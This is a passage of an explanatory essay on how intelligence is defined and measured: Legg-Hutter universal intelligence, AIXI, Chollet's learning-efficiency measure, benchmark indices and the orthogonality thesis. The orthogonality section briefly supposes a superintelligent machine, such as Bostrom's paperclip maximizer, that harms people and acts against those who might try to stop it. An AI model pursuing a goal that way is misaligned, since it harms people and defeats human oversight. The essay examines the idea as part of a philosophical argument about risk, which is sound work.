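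Russell, like Legg and Hutter, defines intelligence by expected success, because a stupid choice can turn out well by luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who answers yes in the thirteenth round. By then any sensible player will answer yes. A player too dim to have noticed the pattern might answer no and survive.

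Legg and Hutter turn their phrase into mathematics by describing an agent and an environment that take turns sending each other signals. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent sends back an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and earns a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

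The reward tells the agent what its goal is, much as treats do for a dog. Legg and Hutter require that an environment's rewards never add up to more than 1. An agent's universal intelligence is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. This set includes environments with random events, as long as a computer could work out the probabilities. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in $\mu$.

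$K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The programs run on one fixed universal Turing machine, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, so the simplest environments count the most.

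This weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule "add two," which gives 10 next. It also fits the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$, which gives 58. On an intelligence test, the correct answer is 10, and Legg and Hutter likewise want their measure to favor agents that expect simple patterns.

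Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure. It would receive a high reward in the chess environment, but describing chess takes a fairly long program, so that environment has little weight, and Deep Blue would fail in almost every other one. A crude program that keeps a table of which action has led to reward after each observation would score higher, because it could exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

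### AIXI, the ideal agent

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by simplicity. After each observation, it shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted what happened. It then evaluates all possible future sequences of actions and observations and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

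Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Even if one could, working through all those futures would take far too much computation. The score $\Upsilon$ also depends on Kolmogorov complexity and so is incomputable, which is why Legg and Hutter offered it as a definition rather than a test. They suggested that testers could estimate it by generating random environments, running the agent in each and weighting the results. Legg and Joel Veness later developed an approximation for real agents in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

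The score depends on an agent's goals as well as its skill. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe a twin of AIXI that minimizes reward as expertly as AIXI maximizes it. The twin gets the lowest possible score, although that score is exactly as hard to get as the highest. A superintelligence that ignored the reward signal to pursue something else could also score badly. This is a problem for using the score in the risk argument, which concerns machines that are very good at reaching goals nobody gave them. The informal definition doesn't have this problem because it allows the goals to be the agent's own.

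### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

Suppose there are only two environments, X and Y. The shortest description of X on the reference machine is 2 bits long and that of Y is 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y, and agent B earns 0.5 in X and 1.0 in Y. Their scores are

$$\Upsilon(A)=\tfrac14(0.9)+\tfrac1{32}(0.1)\approx0.228,\qquad \Upsilon(B)=\tfrac14(0.5)+\tfrac1{32}(1.0)\approx0.156$$

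On a different reference machine, Y might have the 2-bit description and X the 5-bit one. The agents behave exactly as before, but now B is ahead:

| | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Score if X is simpler | Score if Y is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.266 |

A well-known theorem shows that switching reference machines changes a string's complexity by at most the length of the translating program, because universal machines can simulate one another. A three-bit difference is negligible for a string with a complexity of a million bits, but $\Upsilon$ has the complexity in an exponent, where three bits change a weight by a factor of eight.

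Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machines were simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter proved that without some such restriction, a change of reference machine can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to zero while the best possible score is close to 1. They took the first action of AIXI as defined by one machine, then chose a second machine that puts nearly all the weight on an environment where this action leads to zero reward forever and any other action leads to full reward forever. AIXI gets its low score on the second machine. They also proved that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. They called Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective."

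Leike and Hutter also showed that AIXI itself can fail if it runs on a badly chosen machine. On machines they constructed, AIXI starts out almost certain that departing from some arbitrary policy will end all reward. It then sticks to the policy unless the reward it expects is already close to zero, so it never collects the evidence that would correct its belief.

The obvious defense is that such machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but a natural machine is hard to define. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive a preferred set of machines from how easily they simulate each other, and found that the calculation has no solution. Another approach is to require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but someone must still choose the standard. Requiring a short translator in only one direction would not rule out much. Leike and Hutter calculate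 that a machine that makes AIXI stick to a policy whenever the policy's expected reward exceeds 0.001 needs only ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects instead that the simplest environments determine nearly the whole score. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's performance in them hardly affects its $\Upsilon$. This is less damaging than it sounds, because short programs can produce very intricate behavior. Still, the kinds of tasks that matter to the risk argument, such as running a company or breaking into a bank's computers, presumably take more than 100 bits to describe.

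These results show that the formula cannot give every agent an objective score. They weaken the idea behind it much less, because the risk argument is about a machine that does well in this world, and nobody has to weigh this world against all the other computable ones to judge that. Whether any single ranking of minds makes sense is a broader question.

### What the measure assumes about computation

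The Legg-Hutter measure does not assume the computational theory of mind. It uses Turing machines and program lengths only to describe environments. An agent can be any mapping from histories of observations, rewards and actions to probabilities for the next action. Legg and Hutter say that it could be an incomputable function, "or even a human pushing buttons on a keyboard." AIXI, the most intelligent agent by their definition, is incomputable, so no computer could run it.

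They had practical reasons to restrict the environments to computable ones. Without this restriction there would be uncountably many environments, most with too little structure for any agent to learn from, and no computer could use them as tests. The restriction applies only to the environments, so it doesn't imply that the agents being tested must be computable.

Legg and Hutter describe a result that would count against the computational theory. If someone proved an upper limit on $\Upsilon$ for machines that people could feasibly build, and humans then scored above it, humans would have "some incomputable element" that made a practical difference. Nobody has proved such a limit or shown that humans exceed it, but the measure allows for this result, so it does not presuppose that minds are computers.

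Anyone who uses the measure to predict what a machine would do in the real world makes an assumption about people, because the machine's environment then includes them. If their behavior were incomputable in some way that mattered, no environment in $E$ would match the world exactly, and a high score would be weaker evidence of real success. Legg and Hutter reply that known physics contains no incomputable laws, and that even if the universe did have an incomputable element, a computable approximation would be accurate in a huge range of situations. This is close to the simulation claim but much weaker, since the approximation only has to be good enough to act on.

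Legg and Hutter's definition does not rely on the constitution claim. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in a table too large to build in practice. Legg and Hutter answer that if such a machine succeeded in a wide range of environments, it would be highly intelligent by their definition. They take the same view of Searle's Chinese room. Understanding matters to them only if it affects performance, and if it does, $\Upsilon$ already reflects it. They call their approach "unabashedly functional." Michael Timothy Bennett objects that software has no behavior apart from the hardware that runs it, which makes it doubtful that a program has a score of its own.

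### Efficiency at learning new skills

On the best-known rival account, Block's machine would have almost no intelligence, however well it performed. François Chollet, then at Google, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argues that developers can produce as much skill as they like at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. A human grandmaster must have learned chess with a general ability that they could also use for other things, but a chess program needn't have any such ability. Chollet attributes the intelligence behind the program to its programmers.

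His formula is more complicated than Legg and Hutter's. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$I=\operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\Big[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}\Pr(C)\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\Big]$$

The average is over the tasks $T$ in a chosen range. A task counts as solved at skill level $\theta_T$, and $\omega_T$ is the value the assessor places on solving it. The sum is over the courses of training $C$ that bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability.

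In the fraction, $GD$, the generalization difficulty, is the share of a solution that neither the system's starting state nor perfect performance in training would supply. $P$, for priors, is the share of the solution already in the system at the start. $E$, for experience, is the amount of new and relevant information the system receives along the way. Two systems might reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, both starting with priors of 0.1. If one needs 0.2 of experience and the other needs 0.7, the first gets 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and the second gets 0.6/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.75. A system that could do the task from the start has a generalization difficulty near zero, so it scores near zero.

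Both measures rank Deep Blue low, Legg and Hutter's because it can only play chess and Chollet's because it didn't learn to play. A machine that came with excellent built-in solutions to millions of varied tasks and learned nothing further would rank very high on Legg and Hutter's measure and very low on Chollet's. The two measures would probably also differ on how a bright child compares with an experienced adult who no longer learns much. Legg and Hutter's measure does favor fast learning, since an agent that adapts sooner collects more reward, but it doesn't deduct anything for knowledge the agent already has.

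They also refuse to judge intelligence by the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Chollet also mostly sets aside computing power and energy, and counts only the information a system uses. But he thinks an intelligence score is meaningful only for a stated range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range researchers can sensibly use at present.

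Chollet's formalism relies more on computation than Legg and Hutter's. He represents the intelligent system itself as programs and bit strings on a universal Turing machine, because otherwise he couldn't measure how much of a solution the system already contained. Applying the formula to a person would therefore mean treating that person as a program. His practical tests avoid this by giving people and machines the same unfamiliar puzzles.

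These tests, the ARC-AGI benchmarks, have provided a real case in which a model achieved something difficult but seemed to learn inefficiently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but first did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking puzzle games with no instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to the test setup and reports that the score tripled when researchers let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

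Five weeks later the gap had nearly closed. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the newer model scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9 percent when it could reuse its earlier reasoning. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. In June, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) still cited poor results on novel puzzles as a reason why strong performance on knowledge tasks would not satisfy Chollet's definition, but that evidence is now out of date.

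Astra's result doesn't show that it would score well on the 2019 formula. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reduces efficiency to the number of actions a player needs in an unfamiliar game. This leaves out what the model absorbed in training, which belongs among the priors in Chollet's denominator. Chollet had written that such a test should assume only the knowledge people are born with, such as that objects persist and that agents have goals. He added that researchers should not use it on systems that have more knowledge than that, as a model trained on much of the internet does.

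One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning is all there is to intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is one manifestation of it. That seems right, and both accounts leave room for superintelligence. Chollet sees no reason in principle why human learning efficiency should be an upper limit.

Success in reaching goals is more directly relevant to the risk argument, because a machine that needed vast amounts of data to learn hacking could still break into a power grid. Chollet's measure would be more useful for judging what happens after the defenders change the system. Legg and Hutter observe that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers rewrote it.

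## Whether minds can be ranked on a single scale

Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a single number. Many people who have never seen the formula talk as if such a number existed, with a mouse having a little intelligence, a chimpanzee more, a person more still, and a superintelligence more than any person. Bostrom's 2014 book describes AI progress this way, with a machine that starts far below the human baseline, reaches it, matches humanity's combined intellect and then far exceeds it. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, compared this picture to a sound level in decibels, with a small animal at the quiet end and a genius at the loud end. A scale like that makes it easy to imagine an intelligence greater than a genius's.

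The weakest form of the assumption is that minds can be ordered by intelligence, so that of any two minds, either one is more intelligent or they are equal. A stronger form is that the gaps between minds can also be measured, as a thermometer measures differences in temperature. The strongest form is that ratios are meaningful too, so that one mind could be twice as intelligent as another, just as one object can be twice as heavy as another. Critics usually dispute the ordering, because both stronger forms depend on it.

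### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in detail against ranking minds on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Legg and Hutter's informal definition is nearly the same, so the dispute is about whether anyone can reduce this capacity to one number without arbitrary choices.

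Critics object that "human level," the usual landmark on the scale, shifts because people stop treating an ability as a mark of real intelligence once machines have it, as happened with chess. They also call it vague, because nobody knows how to weigh a machine's strengths against its weaknesses, and arguably unprincipled. Humans learn languages easily but struggle with abstract logic, have a very small working memory, and can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, but nobody uses them as the standard.

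The complaint about shifting is the weakest of these. People may have revised their opinion of chess because they learned that a machine can play it brilliantly without being able to do much else. The complaint about vagueness is more serious, and it leads to the central argument. To build a scale, someone has to divide all cognitive work into types of task, give each type a weight, score the system on each and combine the results. One such model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that another model, about equally plausible, will always give a very different result. Leike and Hutter's theorems support a similar argument mathematically, since the choice of reference machine is also arbitrary and can also reverse the ranking.

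Animals are also hard to rank on a single scale. Kelly challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is not very intelligent in most other ways. Zoologists have measures for many kinds of animal cognition, but none that combines them all.

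A scale would be less arbitrary if one real capacity lay behind performance on all these tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one does. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but they see no reason to think it uses the same capacity as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out of the scale would exclude much of what brains do and much of what AI researchers have worked on.

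Chilson and Schwitzgebel call what AI has "strange intelligence." An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, in how it behaves or in how it works inside. A strange one combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that people don't expect, sometimes within a single domain. Image classifiers, for example, can identify objects under a huge range of conditions but then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Engineers can also make them fail by changing an image in ways that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers respond consistently to features of the data that are invisible to people. The mistakes come from a different way of seeing, much as optical illusions come from ours, though critics have taken them as proof that the programs understand nothing. A single bizarre error is therefore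 poor evidence of whether a system has general intelligence, and so is a high score on an IQ test.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI's architecture differs from the brain's, so they think a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is much less likely than a very capable system with gaps. This forecast doesn't follow from the argument about weights and has little support. A different architecture will probably give a machine different weak points from ours, but the machine may still be no worse than people, even there. Stockfish, for example, plays chess very differently from people and still beats every human player.

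Kelly bases a similar forecast on the engineering principle that no design can be the best at everything, so a mind that does many things will do each of them worse than a specialist would. He observes that after two centuries of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does physically. But the trade-off applies to designs with similar resources. A machine with far more computing power than a brain could be worse than the best possible specialist in every field and still better than every human, since people are not the best possible specialists either. It could also contain specialists and pass each task to the right one.

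### Crane, realists and pluralists

Tim Crane, a philosopher of mind at Central European University in Vienna, rejects the scale for another reason. In his interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, he classes "intelligent" with "moral" and "rational" as a word people use to evaluate. Someone can think intelligently or unintelligently, so intelligence, he argues, is a standard for judging thought and has no hidden nature for scientists to uncover. Calling someone emotionally intelligent, for example, is a judgment that depends heavily on context. Crane concludes that there is no scale running from a bacterium up to the philosopher David Chalmers, and no such thing as Bostrom's superintelligence.

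The conclusion about superintelligence goes too far. Calling someone a good cook is also an evaluation, and nobody expects to discover the hidden nature of good cooking, but one cook can still make every dish better than another cook does. Bostrom's definition requires only comparisons of this kind. Crane's point does apply to domains where people disagree about what good performance is. It is fairly clear what it would take to greatly exceed people at designing circuits, but much less clear for comforting a friend.

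In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) argue that disagreements like these are common throughout AI research but mostly go unstated. They call the two sides realists and pluralists. Realists believe that a single universal process constitutes intelligence, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists reject all three beliefs and think there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to the setting in which it developed.

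The desert ant, one of their examples, finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking how far it has walked and in which directions. The same method would be disastrous in a forest, where animals do better by using landmarks. A realist would say that both methods are approximate solutions to one problem, planning a path under uncertainty. A pluralist would answer that human observers impose the category of "path planning" on the ant.

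Realists and pluralists also interpret the same AI results differently. When larger models improve at many tasks together, realists see progress toward general intelligence, while pluralists see developers getting better at the benchmarks they chose. Oldenburg and colleagues add that realists tend to see superintelligence as the main risk, while pluralists tend to worry about separate harms in separate settings.

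Strict pluralism has serious drawbacks. If every successful adaptation counts as intelligence, the word applies to all surviving species and no longer distinguishes anything, as Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If all comparisons between different kinds of system are mistakes, then it was a mistake to say that Deep Blue played better than Kasparov. Oldenburg and colleagues also describe an intermediate position, on which one system can be more intelligent than another *at a given task*, and Bostrom's definition requires only this.

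### What needs a scale

The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized Bostrom's book for assuming that intelligence has "a well-defined, one-dimensional value." Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom himself calls the single dimension inessential and suggests representing a mind's abilities as a surface in a space of many dimensions. Bostrom does write equations in which intelligence grows over time, but labels them "intended for illustration only." He also imagines learning that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455, and says this would tell us almost nothing about what it could do, since it might just have special tricks for IQ tests.

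Bensinger agrees that any overall score for Deep Blue or Google Maps would hide important skills and deficits. He still defends the risk argument, so he is hard to place in either of the two camps that Oldenburg and colleagues describe.

The definition of superintelligence does not require a single scale for ranking minds. Suppose there are three domains, each scored from 0 to 10, and people score 5 in all of them.

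| | Scores | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 1, 1, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| System A | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 |
| System B | 9, 9, 2 | 6.7 | 3.75 |

System A is ahead whatever the weights are. If $a_i$ is its score in domain $i$, $h_i$ is the human score and $w_i$ is the weight, then

$$\sum_i w_i\,(a_i-h_i)>0$$

whenever $a_i$ is greater than $h_i$ in every domain and the weights are positive. Someone could even leave out the numbers and just check who does better in each domain. System B is ahead with equal weights, but falls behind as soon as the third domain gets more than four-sevenths of the total weight. Whether B is "more intelligent than people" has no answer until someone chooses the weights, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that nothing forces the choice.

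Bostrom's definition describes something like System A, but two of its phrases complicate the ranking. "Virtually all" domains allows exceptions, and a single exception can reverse the ranking if it matters enough, so the definition relies on a rough judgment that the exceptions are unimportant. "Greatly exceeds" requires knowing how far ahead one mind is, as well as which mind is ahead. Some domains have a measure for this. In chess, for example, the gap between two ratings corresponds to an expected result. But a chess margin can't be converted into a margin in persuasion, so readers have to judge "greatly" separately in each domain.

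Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that exponential growth in intelligence requires a linear ordering to plot against time. An ordering alone is not enough, however. Suppose a machine scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years, which is exponential growth. Relabeling those scores as 1, 2, 3 and 4 preserves their order but makes the growth linear. Unless the gaps between scores mean something, there is no way to say which description is correct.

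The question of how long it will take to get from human level to superintelligence has a similar problem. If a machine overtakes people at mathematics first, at hacking two years later, and at managing a company seven years after that, it could have reached human level anywhere in that nine-year period, depending on how we weight these abilities.

The argument for an intelligence explosion can be made without an overall scale of intelligence. Bensinger quotes a version by Chalmers in which systems that are good at programming create systems that are better still, and various reasoning abilities rise along with programming ability. This version needs a measure of programming ability and evidence that the other abilities rise with it. Bensinger lists as an open question whether they would keep pace or lag far behind. Correlations between abilities therefore matter even to people who don't believe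 in a single scale.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others, and later researchers have found the same pattern across many test batteries and populations. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test, for example, is likely to be better than average at mental rotation or remembering digits. Spearman proposed that a single general factor, *g*, underlies this pattern. A statistician can look for such a factor by finding the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between people. This combination typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation.

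These correlations are strong evidence that one number can summarize a good deal about how people differ on such tests, but much weaker evidence that the number measures a single thing in the brain. The English psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that many small, unrelated abilities could produce the same pattern. Suppose there are 100 abilities, each varying independently from person to person, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25 abilities, and their scores will have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5, so a general factor will appear in the statistics even though no general ability exists.

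The *g* factor also describes differences among members of one species, who share a basic brain design. Tall people tend to have long arms and big feet, so a single "size" factor would summarize human bodies fairly well, but it wouldn't determine whether a giraffe is bigger than a hippopotamus. Similarly, *g* doesn't provide a way to rank an octopus or a language model against people.

Some critics distrust the scale because of its history. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published an intelligence test in France in 1905 to identify schoolchildren who needed extra help. In the United States, Henry Goddard and Lewis Terman adapted it to rank people in general, and both men supported eugenics. American officials used low scores to help justify sterilizing people against their will.

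The philosopher Stephen Cave, in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), argues that people used claims of superior intelligence to justify patriarchy and colonial rule long before intelligence tests existed. He suggests that this history also contributes to the fear of superintelligence, because people who associate intelligence with the right to dominate others will expect a more intelligent machine to dominate them.

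This criticism mainly concerns how people use the scale. Spearman's correlations are real whatever the motives of the people who studied them, and a ranking can be accurate without giving anyone a right to rule. The history is still indirectly relevant to whether the ranking is correct, because if people accepted it partly because it flattered them, its popularity is poor evidence for it. The history is also a reason to check whether a writer has argued for the step from "more intelligent" to "in control" or has assumed it. Carlsmith argues for that step by naming particular abilities that confer power, and Cave's history doesn't count against that kind of argument.

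### One dimension in AI benchmarks

Bensinger saw no obvious reason to expect a number as informative as *g* to appear in AI systems. Something rather like it has appeared since. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which places AI models on one scale of "general capability." *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles the item response theory that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. In its standard form, the model is

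$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. If $\alpha_b$ is 0.1, a model ten points above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73 percent and one ten points below scores 27 percent.

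The formula assumes a single scale. Every score rises with $C_m$, so all the benchmarks must rank any two models in the same order, apart from noise. If models' strengths were unrelated, the formula would fit the data badly, but Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that it fits 39 benchmarks very well. In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank models identically. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so models that do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others.

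Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Among children from two to twelve, height correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age, but tall eight-year-olds don't know many more words than short ones. AI developers also give each generation more data and computing power and try to improve many scores at once, so scores could rise together even if no single ability underlies them all.

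Factor analyses of language models have found different numbers of factors. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling), while Ilić found one. Epoch AI found a second dimension after removing the dominant one, and named it "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

Models of about the same age do rank differently in different subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's Astra scores 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Astra has a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scores 164 to Fable's 167. Such a small reversal can count as noise in the formula. Large reversals are common between AI models and people, since some benchmarks are easy for nearly everyone and hard for models that do graduate-level mathematics. No single value of $C$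 could represent both a person and a model with opposite strengths. The index is good evidence for a common factor among AI models, but it does not put people and machines on the same scale.

It also orders models much better than it measures the distance between them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch set the units by assigning 130 to one older model and 150 to another, so a score of 174 does not mean a model is 16 percent more capable than one that scores 150, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

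The order of AI models on a quality scale can be more reliable than the measured gaps between them. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) estimated the quality of models from 4,605 benchmark scores and found that the price of a given quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or by about half. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the answers in training, hardly changed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new versions. But the estimated price change shifted by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original figure, because the gaps between models had changed. A curve of AI capability over time also depends on those gaps, so its shape is much less certain than the order of the models on it.

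### The uneven record of research agents

Benchmark tasks are more neatly defined than most work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier," examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 the agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Better models could explain these increases, but so could changes in which tasks researchers gave to the agents.

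The agents' success also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

This gap can fit a single scale, so it isn't proof of strange intelligence. An ordinary student might get 79 percent on an easy exam and 25 percent on a hard one, and human engineers may also find writing this code harder than watching a training run. A single scale of difficulty would also predict the lower success rate on longer tasks. Showing that the agents' profile is inhuman would require comparing their success rates with those of people on the same tasks.

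A benchmark index can be a poor guide to real-world ability. Forecasters sometimes convert a model's index score into a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete at a given success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with data from inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The jobs that researchers delegate to models are probably messier than benchmark tasks, and a score that accurately predicts performance on one can be far off for the other.

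OpenAI's researchers also criticized the agents' research judgment, a weakness that success rates don't capture well, and complained of "AI slop," according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights about the first stage of training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect some human advantages to last, but one OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would.

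## Whether intelligence is independent of goals

A machine that outperformed people at everything would be no danger if great intelligence always came with good aims, so the risk argument needs a premise that rules this out. The usual one is the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states it as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal as a step toward something else. "Orthogonal" means "at right angles," like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is goals, the thesis holds that nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent.

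Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could harm people without hating them, because their bodies contain matter it could use and they might try to stop it. He also imagines machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculate the digits of pi. He thought a machine with a simple goal like these would be easier to build than one with human values.

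### Means, ends and Hume

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, which is roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Skill at finding good plans can serve any goal, just as the same navigation app can direct an ambulance to a hospital or a robber to a bank. He allows a few exceptions, which is why the thesis includes the words "more or less." A very simple system might not have room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

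The thesis resembles a view of the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. If Hume was right, learning more facts, even moral ones, cannot by itself give a machine new motives. But Bostrom does not rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, he argues, a machine might have another desire strong enough to override them, or might become highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might also work so differently from people that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires. The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) observes that he answers critics by appealing to final goals that are stable and overwhelming. He largely assumes that a very intelligent mind could have such goals.

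Bostrom also separates intelligence from a richer sense of rationality, in which preferences themselves can be irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he prefers agony next Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, but Bostrom replies that such a man could still be excellent at planning, including at getting his dental appointments on Tuesdays.

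All this concerns what is logically possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence some arbitrary goal might be hard in practice. *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* defends a more practical claim. It first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. It then argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with any of an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build, directly or indirectly.

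The risk argument can also rely on a weaker claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the thesis as roughly the claim that training a very capable AI doesn't *guarantee* that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This would be true even if most intelligent machines turned out to be kind.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon accept both premises of the risk argument but deny that the premises can be combined. They think both are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

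Since Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparison with people, they take the singularity claim to be about general intelligence, a broad human-like ability that includes reflecting on one's own goals. They take the orthogonality thesis to be about instrumental intelligence, which treats goals as given. With the two meanings spelled out, the argument runs:

- AI with superhuman *general* intelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
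- Any level of *instrumental* intelligence can go with any goal.
- So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. An obvious reply is that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon agree, but point out that the second premise would then cover only part of a superintelligence's intelligence, and the rest might affect its goals.

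Müller and Cannon therefore try to repair the argument by using one meaning of intelligence throughout. If both premises refer to general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. People reflect on their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and sometimes revise them and act accordingly. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to think there are better things to do. An intellect that greatly exceeded people in virtually all domains should be able to do the same, so Müller and Cannon think the orthogonality thesis would need "very substantial new arguments" to be credible for general intelligence.

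### Why AlphaZero is no threat
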